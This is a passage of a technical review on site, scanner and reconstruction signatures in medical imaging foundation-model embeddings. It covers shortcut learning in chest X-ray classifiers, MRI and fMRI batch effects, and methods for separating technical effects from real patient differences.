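Developers who enlarge a collection usually change several other things too. More slides tend to bring more laboratories, and a bigger collection justifies a bigger network. Virchow2 was trained on twice as many slides as Virchow, but its developers also introduced a new way of keeping embeddings spread out. Virchow2 was also the only encoder in the BEETLE comparison trained at four magnifications. Alber and colleagues used four magnifications for Atlas 2 too, so the range of magnifications may be one reason both models are robust. Most collections are private, so outsiders cannot count their laboratories or check their overlap with a benchmark.

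A few pairs of encoders differ in fewer ways. CONCH v1.5 began as a copy of UNI and stayed nearly the same size, but its developers trained it further on 1.26 million captioned images. Its RI on Camelyon is 0.774, compared with 0.108 for UNI, and its hospital accuracy is 91.3%, the lowest of the 20 pathology encoders. Captions plausibly help because they describe the tissue and rarely the shade of the stain, so images of the same disease from different laboratories get similar targets. But the captioned images came from publications and teaching material, and probably also added many new stains. Training with captions doesn't guarantee a high RI, since the vision-language model MUSK has an RI of only 0.366.

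The company Lunit trained another pair of encoders, both on the same data. The one trained with Barlow Twins, an objective that makes two views of an image agree while keeping the coordinates of the embedding uncorrelated, was more robust on BEETLE than the one trained with DINO. But the first encoder is a convolutional network and the second a transformer, so the architecture could also explain the difference. Lin and colleagues kept both the data and the architecture the same in a small experiment, and found more information about the institution in a self-supervised network than in one trained with diagnostic labels. All three comparisons suggest that the training objective matters, although the data also differed in the first and the architecture in the second.

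### What a controlled experiment would vary

A controlled experiment would change one factor at a time. To test the effect of the number of laboratories, researchers could train the same network on 100,000 slides from one laboratory, 10,000 from each of ten, or 1,000 from each of 100, with the same mix of organs and diagnoses. Separate series would vary the number of slides, the size of the network and the training objective. Researchers would then test every encoder with hospital probes, neighbor scores and biased training, using slides from hospitals absent from all the pretraining data.

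Testing three settings of each of the four factors in every combination requires training 81 encoders, not counting repeats. HERO took about ten days to train on 32 A100 processors, so training 81 encoders of that size would take more than two years on the same processors.

*Nanopath* (2026) is an open framework for running such experiments with less computation. It limits each run to one million tile presentations from TCGA and a fixed amount of computation. A typical run trains an encoder with 22 million parameters in about an hour on one H100 GPU, and evaluation takes up to 25 minutes more. Contributors had submitted 1,269 runs by September 2026. The median margin, measured on Camelyon and the non-TCGA part of the esophageal dataset, counts for 15% of the current score.

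The leading runs so far don't isolate the cause of robustness, because contributors compete for a high overall score and often change several things at once. One run added more and larger crops, strengthened the rule that spreads embeddings out, and removed directions that respond to brightness and color. Its overall score rose from 0.659 to 0.668, but we can't tell from that how each change affected the margin.

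An 81-encoder experiment at this scale would take about five days on a single processor. It could compare objectives and numbers of laboratories fairly if the researchers balanced the cancer types, which differ between TCGA's institutions. It couldn't test the effect of millions of slides or billions of parameters. Most runs also start from a network already trained on photographs, and such a network can distinguish hospitals before it has trained on any tissue, as DINOv2-B does.

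## Scanner, reconstruction and hospital signatures in radiology models

A network trained only on photographs can separate images from two pathology laboratories, so a site signature doesn't depend on medical pretraining. Radiology researchers have tested this more directly by running site probes on networks with random weights and on raw images. Hospital shortcuts also have a longer history in radiology, starting with supervised chest X-ray classifiers.

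### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained networks on images from Mount Sinai, NIH or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUCs for detecting pneumonia.

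| Training images | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both, pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled AUC of 0.931 is much higher than the same network's AUC within either hospital because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. About 91% of the pneumonia images therefore came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the other images did. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC of about (0.91 + 0.80)/2, or 0.86, without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

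The odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at NIH. This naturally occurring correlation is stronger than the one built into the 0.83/0.17 mix of CAMELYON16 tiles, where the odds ratio was 25. Some of the difference between the hospitals may come from the labels, because a different program extracted them from each hospital's radiology reports.

A network trained to recognize the hospital correctly classified 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Networks could also identify which department an image came from, which matters because inpatients and emergency patients have different rates of disease.

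To isolate the effect of unequal disease rates, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test images. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the AUC rose on the pooled images but not in Indiana.

With the natural data, the network trained on both hospitals still had the highest AUC in Indiana. Only 39 images there showed pneumonia, so the 95% interval around its AUC of 0.815 is wide (0.745–0.885). Pooling the two hospitals' data may not have harmed this network, but it made the internal test score misleading.

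### COVID-19 classifiers

In 2020, many groups trained COVID-19 classifiers by combining X-rays of infected patients with older images from other sources. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) calls the result worst-case confounding, where a classifier can succeed by recognizing the dataset instead of the disease. The CAMELYON16 experiment had the same confounding when each hospital supplied only one class.

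In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) investigated whether classifiers that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays used shortcuts. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a model representative of those in dozens of studies, then trained hundreds of slightly different versions, because chance during training can change what a network relies on. The models performed worse on new datasets.

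A model can perform well at a new hospital and still rely on a shortcut. In their 2020 preprint, DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts may work equally well elsewhere. For example, patients too ill to stand often have their X-ray taken in bed with a mobile unit. A classifier that treats the look of a mobile X-ray as a sign of severe disease could do well at many hospitals but fail for an ill patient who can still walk to the X-ray room. External tests therefore need to compare patients who had the same type of examination.

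### Chest X-ray and mammography encoders

Current chest X-ray encoders include RAD-DINO and MedImageInsight from Microsoft and CXR-Foundation from Google. Far fewer systematic comparisons exist for them than for pathology encoders. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (2025), which compares MedImageInsight and CXR-Foundation, notes that few such comparisons exist even on the two most widely used public datasets.

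A probe that separates those two datasets would also be hard to interpret. NIH released its images as PNG files, while many researchers use a compressed JPEG version of MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital. High accuracy could reflect compression instead of the X-ray equipment. A better test would use the original files and match images by diagnosis, patient age, viewing angle and type of X-ray unit.

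The erasure experiment by He and colleagues showed that RAD-DINO's embeddings retain information about treatment, since they encode the presence of chest tubes. A model can use a chest tube as a shortcut in the same way as a hospital signature.

Averaging features across an X-ray can preserve a scanner's traces better than signs of disease, as it can with the tiles of a slide. Suppose an encoder divides an X-ray into 1,000 patches and averages their features. If a nodule changes five patches, averaging shrinks its effect to 0.5% of its original size, while an offset that the scanner adds to every patch remains at full strength. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) studied RAD-DINO and several general-purpose encoders, and averaging may be one reason for the loss it describes.

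Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, summarize two 2026 studies that compared frozen encoders across many mammography datasets. Germani and colleagues trained classifiers on ten pooled datasets and found that errors, confidence and calibration differed between the datasets. Nguyen and colleagues used 15 encoders, training classifiers on three datasets and testing them on twelve others. Pretraining on mammograms did not guarantee robustness, and a general-purpose encoder remained competitive. The better encoders retained clinical information but still reflected the dataset and how its images were acquired, much like the better pathology encoders.

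### What reconstruction leaves in a CT image

CT differs from other imaging in that one scan can produce several images, because software can apply different reconstruction kernels to the same measurements. If a kernel multiplies spatial frequency $f$ by $K(f)$, the noise power at that frequency becomes

$$N_{\text{out}}(f) = |K(f)|^2\,N_{\text{in}}(f).$$

A hard kernel that doubles the strength of fine detail quadruples the noise power at that scale. The resulting texture appears throughout the image, even in uniform areas such as the blood in a large vessel. An encoder could infer the kernel from these areas without any information about disease.

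Dose and slice thickness also affect the noise. With conventional reconstruction, its standard deviation is roughly

$$\sigma \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{dose}\times\text{slice thickness}}}.$$

Cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise, and changing from 5 mm to 1 mm slices multiplies it by about 2.2. Manufacturers' newer reconstruction methods suppress noise in different ways, so two scanners can produce images with different textures even at the same dose.

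The choice of reconstruction kernel can change an emphysema score enough to alter a diagnosis. A common score is the share of lung voxels (three-dimensional pixels) below −950 Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Suppose healthy lung averages −870 and the noise is normally distributed. With a soft kernel and a noise standard deviation of 20, almost no voxels fall below the threshold. With a hard kernel and a noise standard deviation of 60, about 9% do, and the same healthy lung appears to have emphysema.

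Thick slices also remove information. A nodule 3 mm tall fills only 60% of a 5 mm slice, so its contrast with the surrounding lung falls to about 60% of its full value. Adjusting the embedding can't restore details missing from the image.

These effects give strong reason to expect a reconstruction signature in CT embeddings, but they don't show how strongly any particular encoder retains it. In the repeat-scan experiment on five CT systems, no handcrafted feature reached good agreement between systems, but this is only indirect evidence about learned embeddings.

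Researchers could test the kernel's effect directly by reconstructing the same measurements with two kernels and comparing the embeddings. The patient, dose and moment of scanning would be identical, so any difference would come from the kernel. A linear probe tested on new patients would show whether the kernel can be decoded from the embeddings, and a diagnostic classifier would show whether it changes the result. The main obstacle is that scanners usually keep the raw measurements only briefly, so a hospital has to make both reconstructions soon after the scan.

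### Site information before pretraining

For brain MRI, Rahbar tested whether the site signature comes from pretraining. The study used three versions of the encoder from SwinUNETR, a network for segmenting three-dimensional scans. One was pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans from UK Biobank, one was pretrained on CT scans, and one had random weights.

The test scans came from two autism research collections, ABIDE-I (546 people at six sites) and ABIDE-II (a matched set of six different sites). Rahbar averaged the features at each of five depths over the whole scan, then trained linear classifiers on 70% of the people and tested them on the rest. The ABIDE-I scores are averages over 50 random splits.

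To compare tasks with different numbers of categories, the score corrects for chance:

$$d = \max\left(0,\;\frac{a - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}\right),$$

where $a$ is the balanced accuracy and $K$ is the number of categories. Guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. With six sites, a score of 0.948 means a balanced accuracy of about 96%. The table shows site scores at the deepest level and the best score for age, sex or autism diagnosis at any depth. For age, the score is the share of variation explained ($R^2$), so it is only roughly comparable.

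| Encoder | Site, ABIDE-I | Best other target, ABIDE-I | Site, ABIDE-II | Best other target, ABIDE-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on brain MRI | 0.948 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Pretrained on CT | 0.926 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Untrained | 0.956 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The untrained encoder's embeddings predicted the site at least as well as those of the pretrained encoders. In 200 matched splits of ABIDE-I, the scores were equivalent within a margin of 0.05. Two other untrained architectures, a vision transformer and a convolutional network, also scored above 0.9 on average. Random layers mix their inputs but often preserve enough differences for a linear probe to separate the sites.

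Rahbar's other control used no encoder, only scans shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels. These predicted site with a score of 0.95, but sex with only 0.33 and age with 0.07. The scores come from a single split of 331 people, so small differences from the encoders' scores mean little.

Neither the untrained encoder nor the raw image scored much lower than the pretrained encoder. The first result rules out pretraining as the source of the signature, and the second shows that the architecture did not make it decodable. The site information must therefore already be easy to decode from the scans.

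The small image size suggests that the signature comes mainly from coarse features. Each voxel covers about 14 mm, which removes most fine noise and sharpness and leaves mainly overall brightness, contrast between large regions and the position of the head. Rahbar didn't align the heads to a template or correct uneven brightness, so standard preprocessing might weaken the signature. It probably wouldn't remove it, since the source of scans could still be predicted after such preprocessing in earlier work that Luu and Tuchinov cite. Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis left at least 95% of the site score, although other differences between patients could contribute.

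Two limitations affect what the study shows about pretraining. It covers only two pretrained encoders, both with the same architecture, and their site scores are so high that pretraining had little room to add anything. Every encoder also predicted age, sex and diagnosis poorly, so the comparison might have missed a clinical benefit of pretraining.

Repeating the splits changed the results for these weak predictions. On one split, a pretrained encoder beat the untrained one by at least 0.05 in 5 of 30 comparisons. Over 50 splits, only one such advantage remained, and the untrained encoder led by at least 0.05 in nine comparisons.

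The untrained control doesn't always match a pretrained encoder at identifying where a scan came from. Luu and Tuchinov tested 3DINO, an encoder pretrained on about 100,000 MRI, CT and PET scans. The network identified which of 17 brain MRI datasets a scan came from with 79% balanced accuracy when its weights were random, and 95% after pretraining. Pretraining can therefore make source information easier to extract, even when much of it is already in the scans.

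### Batch effects in functional MRI

Functional MRI records changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer brain activity. Site information is less dominant in these scans than in structural ones. Rahbar calculated the correlations between activity in different brain regions, which predicted site with a score of 0.81 and age with a score of 0.51. After five random layers, the site score was still 0.36, while the age score was close to zero.

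In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested two pretrained encoders, BrainLM and SwiFT. BrainLM learns by filling in hidden parts of regional signals, and SwiFT by contrastive training on whole scans. The table shows the accuracy of logistic regression on their embeddings. The last column, calculated from the published group sizes, gives the accuracy of always choosing the larger diagnostic group.

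| Dataset and condition | Sites | Encoder | Site | Diagnosis | Larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD-200, ADHD | 9 | BrainLM | 93.9% | 65.4% | 64% |
| | | SwiFT | 88.6% | 70.2% | |
| ABIDE-I, autism | 17 | BrainLM | 84.5% | 52.1% | 52% |
| | | SwiFT | 88.7% | 47.9% | |
| FBIRN, schizophrenia | 7 | BrainLM | 54.6% | 48.5% | 51% |
| | | SwiFT | 44.3% | 65.0% | |

Site was much easier to predict than diagnosis in the first two datasets. In FBIRN, the sites had agreed on a scanning protocol to reduce the differences between them, which probably helps explain why site accuracy was lower there. Site accuracy was still far above the 14% expected from guessing. The one site that used a GE scanner, with a different method of data collection, formed a separate cluster.

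Even the ADHD result may depend on the site. Two of the nine sites supplied no patients with ADHD, and the share of patients varied among the others. Always predicting the more common diagnosis at each person's site would be correct for 67% of people, which is more than BrainLM's 65.4% and slightly less than SwiFT's 70.2%.

Tao and colleagues then used two of the sites to create a more extreme correlation between site and diagnosis. When one site supplied only patients and the other only healthy participants, a classifier trained on SwiFT embeddings was 100% accurate. When both sites supplied both groups, accuracy was 60.8%. The test sets had only about 25 to 50 people, so the 60.8% figure is uncertain, but the large difference shows how easily a classifier can learn to recognize site instead of diagnosis.

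After ComBat, nonlinear classifiers could still identify the site for 64% of people with BrainLM and 52% with SwiFT. Tao and colleagues describe diagnosis prediction as essentially unaffected, but the accuracy with which linear classifiers diagnosed people using SwiFT fell from 70–71% to 60–61%. This suggests that part of the original accuracy came from site differences.

They also conclude that the foundation models amplify batch effects compared with ordinary correlations between brain regions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because it includes no untrained BrainLM or SwiFT. Some of the difference could come from the input, since correlations ignore the overall strength of each region's signal, which may vary between scanners and which BrainLM has to reproduce during training.

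Scanner settings don't account for all the differences between batches. Peking University contributed three batches to ADHD-200 from identical scanners with identical settings, yet BrainLM's embeddings of the third formed a distinct cluster. Adjusting for age and sex had little effect on such patterns, so a hospital may need to record when it acquired scans as well as the scanner and settings it used.

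### Why a classifier fails on a new MRI dataset

Being able to decode a scan's source from its embedding doesn't by itself explain why a classifier fails on new data. Luu and Tuchinov examined this using 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets. The classifiers had to identify the MRI sequence rather than a diagnosis. The sequence, such as T1 or T2, determines whether fluid appears dark or bright. It is visible in every scan, so missing information can't explain failure on a new dataset.

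They trained a linear classifier on 16 datasets and tested it on the remaining one. The table gives balanced accuracies. The results for sequence are averaged over the ten datasets that contain more than one sequence. The last column measures whether the difference between sequences points in the same direction in each dataset's embeddings.

| Encoder | Source dataset | Sequence, same dataset | Sequence, new dataset | Direction consistency |
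|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | 95% | 97% | 72% | 0.45 |
| SAM-Med3D | 94% | 93% | 69% | 0.48 |
| BrainFM | 93% | 93% | 55% | 0.30 |
| BrainIAC | 84% | 84% | 50% | 0.46 |
| MedicalNet | 94% | 89% | 44% | 0.21 |
| 3DINO, random weights | 79% | 86% | 50% | 0.44 |

The source dataset was easiest to identify from 3DINO's embeddings, but 3DINO also transferred best to new datasets. It was the only encoder for which neighbors shared the sequence (89%) at least as often as the dataset (87%). Source accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between these encoders, as it was for blood-cell encoders.

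A constant offset between datasets was not the main problem. Luu and Tuchinov subtracted each dataset's mean, and also tried a version that gave each sequence equal weight. Neither significantly improved sequence recognition. A small example shows how this can happen:

| | T1 | T2 | T1, centered | T2, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dataset B | (5, 5) | (5, 7) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

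A classifier trained on dataset A uses the first coordinate, but the sequences in dataset B differ only in the second. Centering gives both datasets the same mean but does not align these directions.

To measure the problem in real embeddings, Luu and Tuchinov calculated an offset $o_{d,m}$ for each sequence $m$ in dataset $d$. It is the mean embedding of that sequence minus the average of the dataset's sequence means. The consistency of a new dataset $h$ is

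$$C(h) = \frac{1}{|M_h|}\sum_{m\in M_h}\cos\left(o_{h,m},\,\bar o_m\right),$$

where $M_h$ is the set of sequences in the new dataset and $\bar o_m$ is the average offset in the training datasets. The score is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular, as in the example.

Across all encoders and held-out datasets, consistency had a rank correlation of 0.60 with accuracy. Part of this correlation is built in, because the consistency score uses the new dataset's labels. But consistency among the training datasets alone also predicted which encoders would transfer better, with a correlation of 0.69 over 11 encoder versions. Consistent directions aren't enough for high accuracy if the sequences lie close together, which may explain BrainIAC's low accuracy.

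Luu and Tuchinov tried four methods of removing dataset information on eight sets of features, and none of the 32 combinations significantly improved sequence recognition on new datasets. They attribute this to the inconsistent directions, which tie sequence information to dataset information. The uneven mix of sequences probably contributes too. Seven datasets contain only one sequence, so their mean features differ from those of other datasets partly because of the sequence, and a method that equalizes the means also removes some sequence information.

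The datasets also differ in preprocessing, with some containing only the brain and others including the skull and scalp. Fat in the scalp is bright on T1 images, so including it changes how different the sequences look. BrainIAC, BrainFM, 3DINO and SAM-Med3D all did better on the five multi-sequence datasets without skulls than on all ten. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from preprocessing rather than from the scanners.

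Brightness scaling also made a large difference. Setting MedicalNet's brightness range by percentiles, as 3DINO does, raised its accuracy on new datasets from 44% to 60%. Giving 3DINO a different scaling lowered its accuracy from 72% to 62%. Developers can test different scalings with little effort before they change the encoder or correct its embeddings.

3DINO and SAM-Med3D were trained on many organs and more than one type of scan. BrainIAC and BrainFM, which specialize in the brain, did not transfer significantly better than an untrained network. Luu and Tuchinov suggest that broad pretraining leads an encoder to represent contrast more consistently. The evidence is limited because each group had only two encoders. The advantage of broad pretraining also mostly disappeared for predicting sex, where every encoder scored between 51% and 69% on new datasets.

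Navarro, Aja-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Site effects persist in MRI foundation models*, report site effects in BrainIAC's embeddings. Luu and Tuchinov describe a related study in which researchers scanned the same 20 people on eight scanners. Encoders trained with information about anatomy or age were robust to changes of scanner, while self-supervised ones, including BrainIAC, were not.

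Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks*, report more positive results for BrainDINO, an encoder trained on about 6.6 million MRI slices from 20 datasets. They report that its frozen features work across clinical tasks with small added networks. This is compatible with the other results because an encoder can support many tasks and still need labeled scans from a new hospital for each one.

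### Headers, markers and reused scans

Radiology files usually include more information about acquisition than pathology slides do. A standard hospital file has a header that can list the scanner model, voltage, slice thickness and reconstruction kernel, so researchers can test for a specific setting instead of a hospital label that combines many differences. Public research files often omit most of these entries, and those that remain can be wrong. Luu and Tuchinov found five scans whose files gave two different voxel sizes, 0.9375 and 1.0 mm. The head will appear about 6% smaller or larger depending on which value the software uses.

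X-rays can also contain visible text and symbols, such as the letter technologists place beside the patient to mark the left or right side. The style and position of this marker vary between hospitals. When Zech and colleagues mapped which parts of an X-ray revealed its hospital, these markers were among the influential areas. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) also lists text and chest drains among known shortcuts. Pathology software avoids most printed labels because it cuts tiles only from the tissue. Radiology developers can mask a marker, but masking can't remove differences in noise or contrast that affect the whole image.

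Encoders are also difficult to compare across studies. Luu and Tuchinov adapted PathoROB's neighbor comparison to MRI, but Rahbar and Tao and colleagues used other datasets and scores. A site score of 0.95 for six sites, an accuracy of 94% for nine and a balanced accuracy of 95% for 17 datasets can't be used to rank the encoders.

Combining public datasets can create hidden overlap between training and test data. *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examined 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs. Some arose through several rounds of copying. For example, the liver CT collection LiTS is part of both AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG, which later became part of AbdomenAtlas 1.1. A developer who pretrains on one collection and tests on another may therefore be testing on the same patients.

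Independent testing is uncommon across medical imaging. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm it in only 173 of the 705 studies they reviewed, and only ten reported calibration or uncertainty.

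## Separating technical effects from real differences between patients

Hospitals differ in whom they treat as well as in how they make images. A cancer center treats more advanced tumors than a local hospital, and the ages and ancestries of a hospital's patients depend on where it is. Developers want to remove the scanner's effect from an embedding without removing differences in tumor stage, which a diagnostic tool needs.

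### How site, patients and images are connected

Embeddings can differ between hospitals for both technical and patient-related reasons. The laboratory's protocol and the scanner change an image's pixels, which changes its embedding. Hospitals also treat different patients. Where people live and how ill they are influence which hospital they attend, while their age, ancestry and disease affect their tissue. Site and tissue are therefore correlated even if every hospital uses identical equipment.

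*When no answer is better than a wrong answer* (Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues, 2025) treats a batch effect as a causal effect, the difference between a person's measurement at one site and the measurement the same person would have had at another. Most patients visit only one hospital, so researchers usually have to compare different people. The comparison gives the batch effect only if the patients at the two sites are alike in everything else that affects the image.

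In TCGA, technical effects seem to explain much more of the site signature than differences between patients do. Howard and colleagues predicted the submitting site from slide images with AUCs of 0.964–0.998 across six cancer types, while a network that used only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged an AUC of 0.623. Clinical records leave out much of what is visible in tissue, so these figures don't measure exactly how much each contributes.

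The same team simulated both paths with breast cancer slides from one hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. They used a network to pick out 23 target slides from 69. It did better when more of the target slides came from estrogen-receptor-negative tumors, which look different under the microscope. When the team added an artificial stain to all the target slides, the AUC reached 1.00, and no normalization method brought it below 0.934. The result depends on the strength of the artificial stain, but it shows that a stain difference can outweigh a real difference between tumors.

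### When site and diagnosis coincide

Suppose a tumor raises some feature by $\beta$ and hospital A's scanner raises it by $\gamma$. If hospital A supplies only tumor slides and hospital B only normal ones, the difference between their averages is

$$\bar y_A - \bar y_B = \beta + \gamma.$$

If the difference is 1.5, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ fit the data exactly as well as $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1.5$. More slides would estimate the sum more precisely, but no statistical method can split it without outside information. TCGA's tissue-source codes have this problem because each is tied to one institution and one cancer type. A correction that removes the differences between codes also removes the differences between cancer types. Grouping slides by institution helps only where an institution supplied several cancer types.

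Tao and colleagues reached perfect accuracy when one site supplied only people with ADHD and the other only healthy people, and accuracy stayed perfect when the sites swapped roles. A classifier also told the two sites apart perfectly when everyone was healthy. Within a single site, where differences between scanners could not help, diagnostic accuracy was 77% at one site and 72% at the other.

### Removing too much

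Partial overlap is more common, and simple corrections can then do harm. In the earlier example of a one-number embedding, normal tissue is at 0, tumor is at 1, and the scanner at site A adds 0.5. If 80% of site A's tiles and 20% of site B's show tumor, the site means are 1.3 and 0.2.

| Tiles | Original value | After subtracting the site mean |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, normal | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Site A, tumor | 1.5 | 0.2 |
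| Site B, normal | 0 | −0.2 |
| Site B, tumor | 1 | 0.8 |

The correction changes the gap between the two sites' tumors from 0.5 to 0.6 and reverses its direction. A classifier trained at site B would put its threshold midway between that site's normal and tumor tiles. Before the correction, this threshold is 0.5, and all of site A's tumors lie above it. After the correction, the threshold is 0.3, and the classifier misses all of them.

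In general, if the scanner adds $b$, tumor adds $\Delta$, and the tumor shares are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the site means differ by

$$b + (p_A - p_B)\,\Delta.$$

Subtracting the means removes both terms, although only $b$ is technical. The correction makes the offset between the sites worse whenever the second term is larger than the first, as it is here (0.6 versus 0.5).

If the developer knows the diagnoses, they can average the normal and tumor tiles separately at each site and give both averages equal weight. The site means become 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, and subtracting each site's mean from its tiles' values aligns the sites perfectly. But this assumes that tumors are equally advanced at both sites. If site A's tumors would measure 1.2 on site B's scanner, compared with 1.0 for site B's own tumors, the estimated scanner effect is 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the correction removes part of the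 difference in severity.

Researchers who combine gene activity data from single cells have the same problem. *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration* (2026) warns that forcing two batches to look identical discards real biological structure when batch and biology are correlated. Some methods in that field therefore leave a cell population uncorrected if it appears in only one batch.

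### Measuring the same tissue or person more than once

Paired rescans avoid the problem because both images show the same tissue. If site A rescanned its slides on site B's scanner, the average difference would be 0.5 whatever the share of tumors. Datasets such as SCORPION use paired rescans, and PLISM also compares stains by using adjacent sections. Neither approach captures differences between two hospitals' patients or the effect of fixation, which happens before the laboratory cuts any sections.

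In brain imaging, volunteers can travel between scanners. Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, scanned nine healthy men at 12 Japanese sites, for a total of 411 sessions. They combined these scans with ordinary data from six of the sites, where each healthy volunteer or psychiatric patient had been to only one scanner. For the strength of the connection between two brain regions, they fitted two equations together:

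$$y_{\text{traveler}} = c + m_{\text{site}} + p_{\text{person}} + e,$$

$$y_{\text{ordinary}} = c + m_{\text{site}} + s_{\text{site, group}} + d_{\text{diagnosis}} + e.$$

The measurement bias $m$ is the effect of the scanner and its settings. The sampling bias $s$ is the effect of whom the site recruited, estimated separately for healthy people and for each diagnosis. The term $p$ is a traveler's own deviation from the average, $d$ is the effect of a disorder, and $e$ is noise. Because the same nine people went to every site, their scans determine $m$, and the remaining difference between sites can then be attributed to $s$.

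The table shows the size of each effect, measured as its standard deviation over 35,778 connections.

| Effect | Size |
|---|---|
| Differences between individual travelers | 0.066 |
| Measurement bias | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Sampling bias, healthy people | 0.027 |
| Sampling bias, schizophrenia | 0.022 |
| Sampling bias, depression | 0.021 |

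A correction that removed the whole difference between sites would therefore also remove the sampling bias, meaning the differences in whom each site recruited, which is nearly as large as the effect of a psychiatric disorder. Small groups differ by chance, which inflates this bias. Yamashita and colleagues tested whether chance alone could explain it. A model in which each site draws on a different subpopulation fitted better, although they had only six sites. If that model is right, adding sites to a study gives a more representative sample than adding people at existing sites.

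The team then subtracted only the measurement bias. On held-out data, this reduced the bias by 29%, compared with 3% for ComBat. This test favored the traveling-subject method, because ComBat did not use the travelers' scans and the same nine men appeared in both halves of the data. In predictions on independent data, ComBat did best for depression and age but made schizophrenia prediction worse than no correction. The traveling-subject method improved all three.

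Traveling-subject studies are expensive, and nine healthy young men can't show whether a scanner affects patients differently. The correction also covers only the scanners that the travelers visited. *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* used it for the main dataset but ComBat for the independent validation data, presumably for this reason. Even with travelers, if all the patients with a disorder come from one site, as the autism patients did, the estimated effect of the disorder includes that site's sampling bias.

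### Matching and adjustment

Most hospitals have only ordinary patient data, but researchers can still choose similar patients at each site, as Kömen and colleagues did by keeping organ and disease the same. The matched variables then can't explain a difference between sites, but unrecorded ones still can. The result also applies only to the kinds of patients the sites have in common.

Sometimes two datasets contain almost no comparable people. Bridgeford and colleagues compared 27 brain imaging datasets in pairs, matching people by age, sex and continent. For 242 of the 351 pairs, matching left fewer than 30 people, too few for the method to give a result. In one of these pairs, one dataset was all female and the other all male, and their age ranges didn't overlap. Of the other 109 pairs, 66% had a detectable batch effect.

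Covariate adjustment keeps every patient in the analysis and uses regression to estimate and remove the effects of age, sex and other recorded variables. Where the sites don't overlap in these variables, the result depends on the shape of the regression curve. Suppose a feature rises by 0.1 a year from age 20 to age 40, from 0 to 2, and then stays constant. Site A's patients are 20–40 years old, site B's are 60–80, and the scanners are identical. The site means are 1 and 2. A straight-line regression averages the two slopes, 0.1 and 0, and predicts that 40 years of age difference should add 2. The actual difference is only 1, so the regression estimates a scanner effect of −1 at site B, and the correction wrongly adds 1 to the feature for every patient there.

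In simulations by Bridgeford and colleagues, regression worked at any degree of overlap when the true relationship was a straight line, but it failed with curved relationships unless the overlap was nearly complete. Matching patients before running the regression solved this problem, but neither approach can correct for an unrecorded variable.

Rahbar tested whether patient differences explained the site signature in brain MRI embeddings by adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis. The adjustment left 95–99.8% of the site score. The score stayed at 0.94 for the encoder pretrained on brain scans and fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the untrained encoder. These three attributes therefore explain very little of the signature. Other differences between the patients at each site, such as how much they moved in the scanner, could explain more, and Rahbar notes that scanning the same people at several sites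 would settle the question.

The reverse check tests whether technical variables alone can predict the biological outcome. In Ndubuisi's breast cancer data, the recorded technical variables did not predict the estrogen-receptor and immune gene groups, with correlations of −0.06 and 0.00. The correlation for the basal group was 0.21, so some of the embedding's apparent success in predicting that group may be due to technical effects.

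### Age, sex and race in embeddings

Demographic information is hard to classify because it can enter the embedding through both technical effects and real differences between patients. Howard and colleagues predicted genetic ancestry from TCGA breast cancer slides with an AUC of 0.798 in ordinary cross-validation. When they kept each site entirely in one fold, the AUC fell to 0.507, no better than guessing, so the network had probably been distinguishing hospitals whose patients differed in ancestry. For colorectal cancer, the AUC fell only from 0.883 to 0.795. Howard and colleagues caution that separating the sites can also hide a real biological association if it occurs at only one of them.

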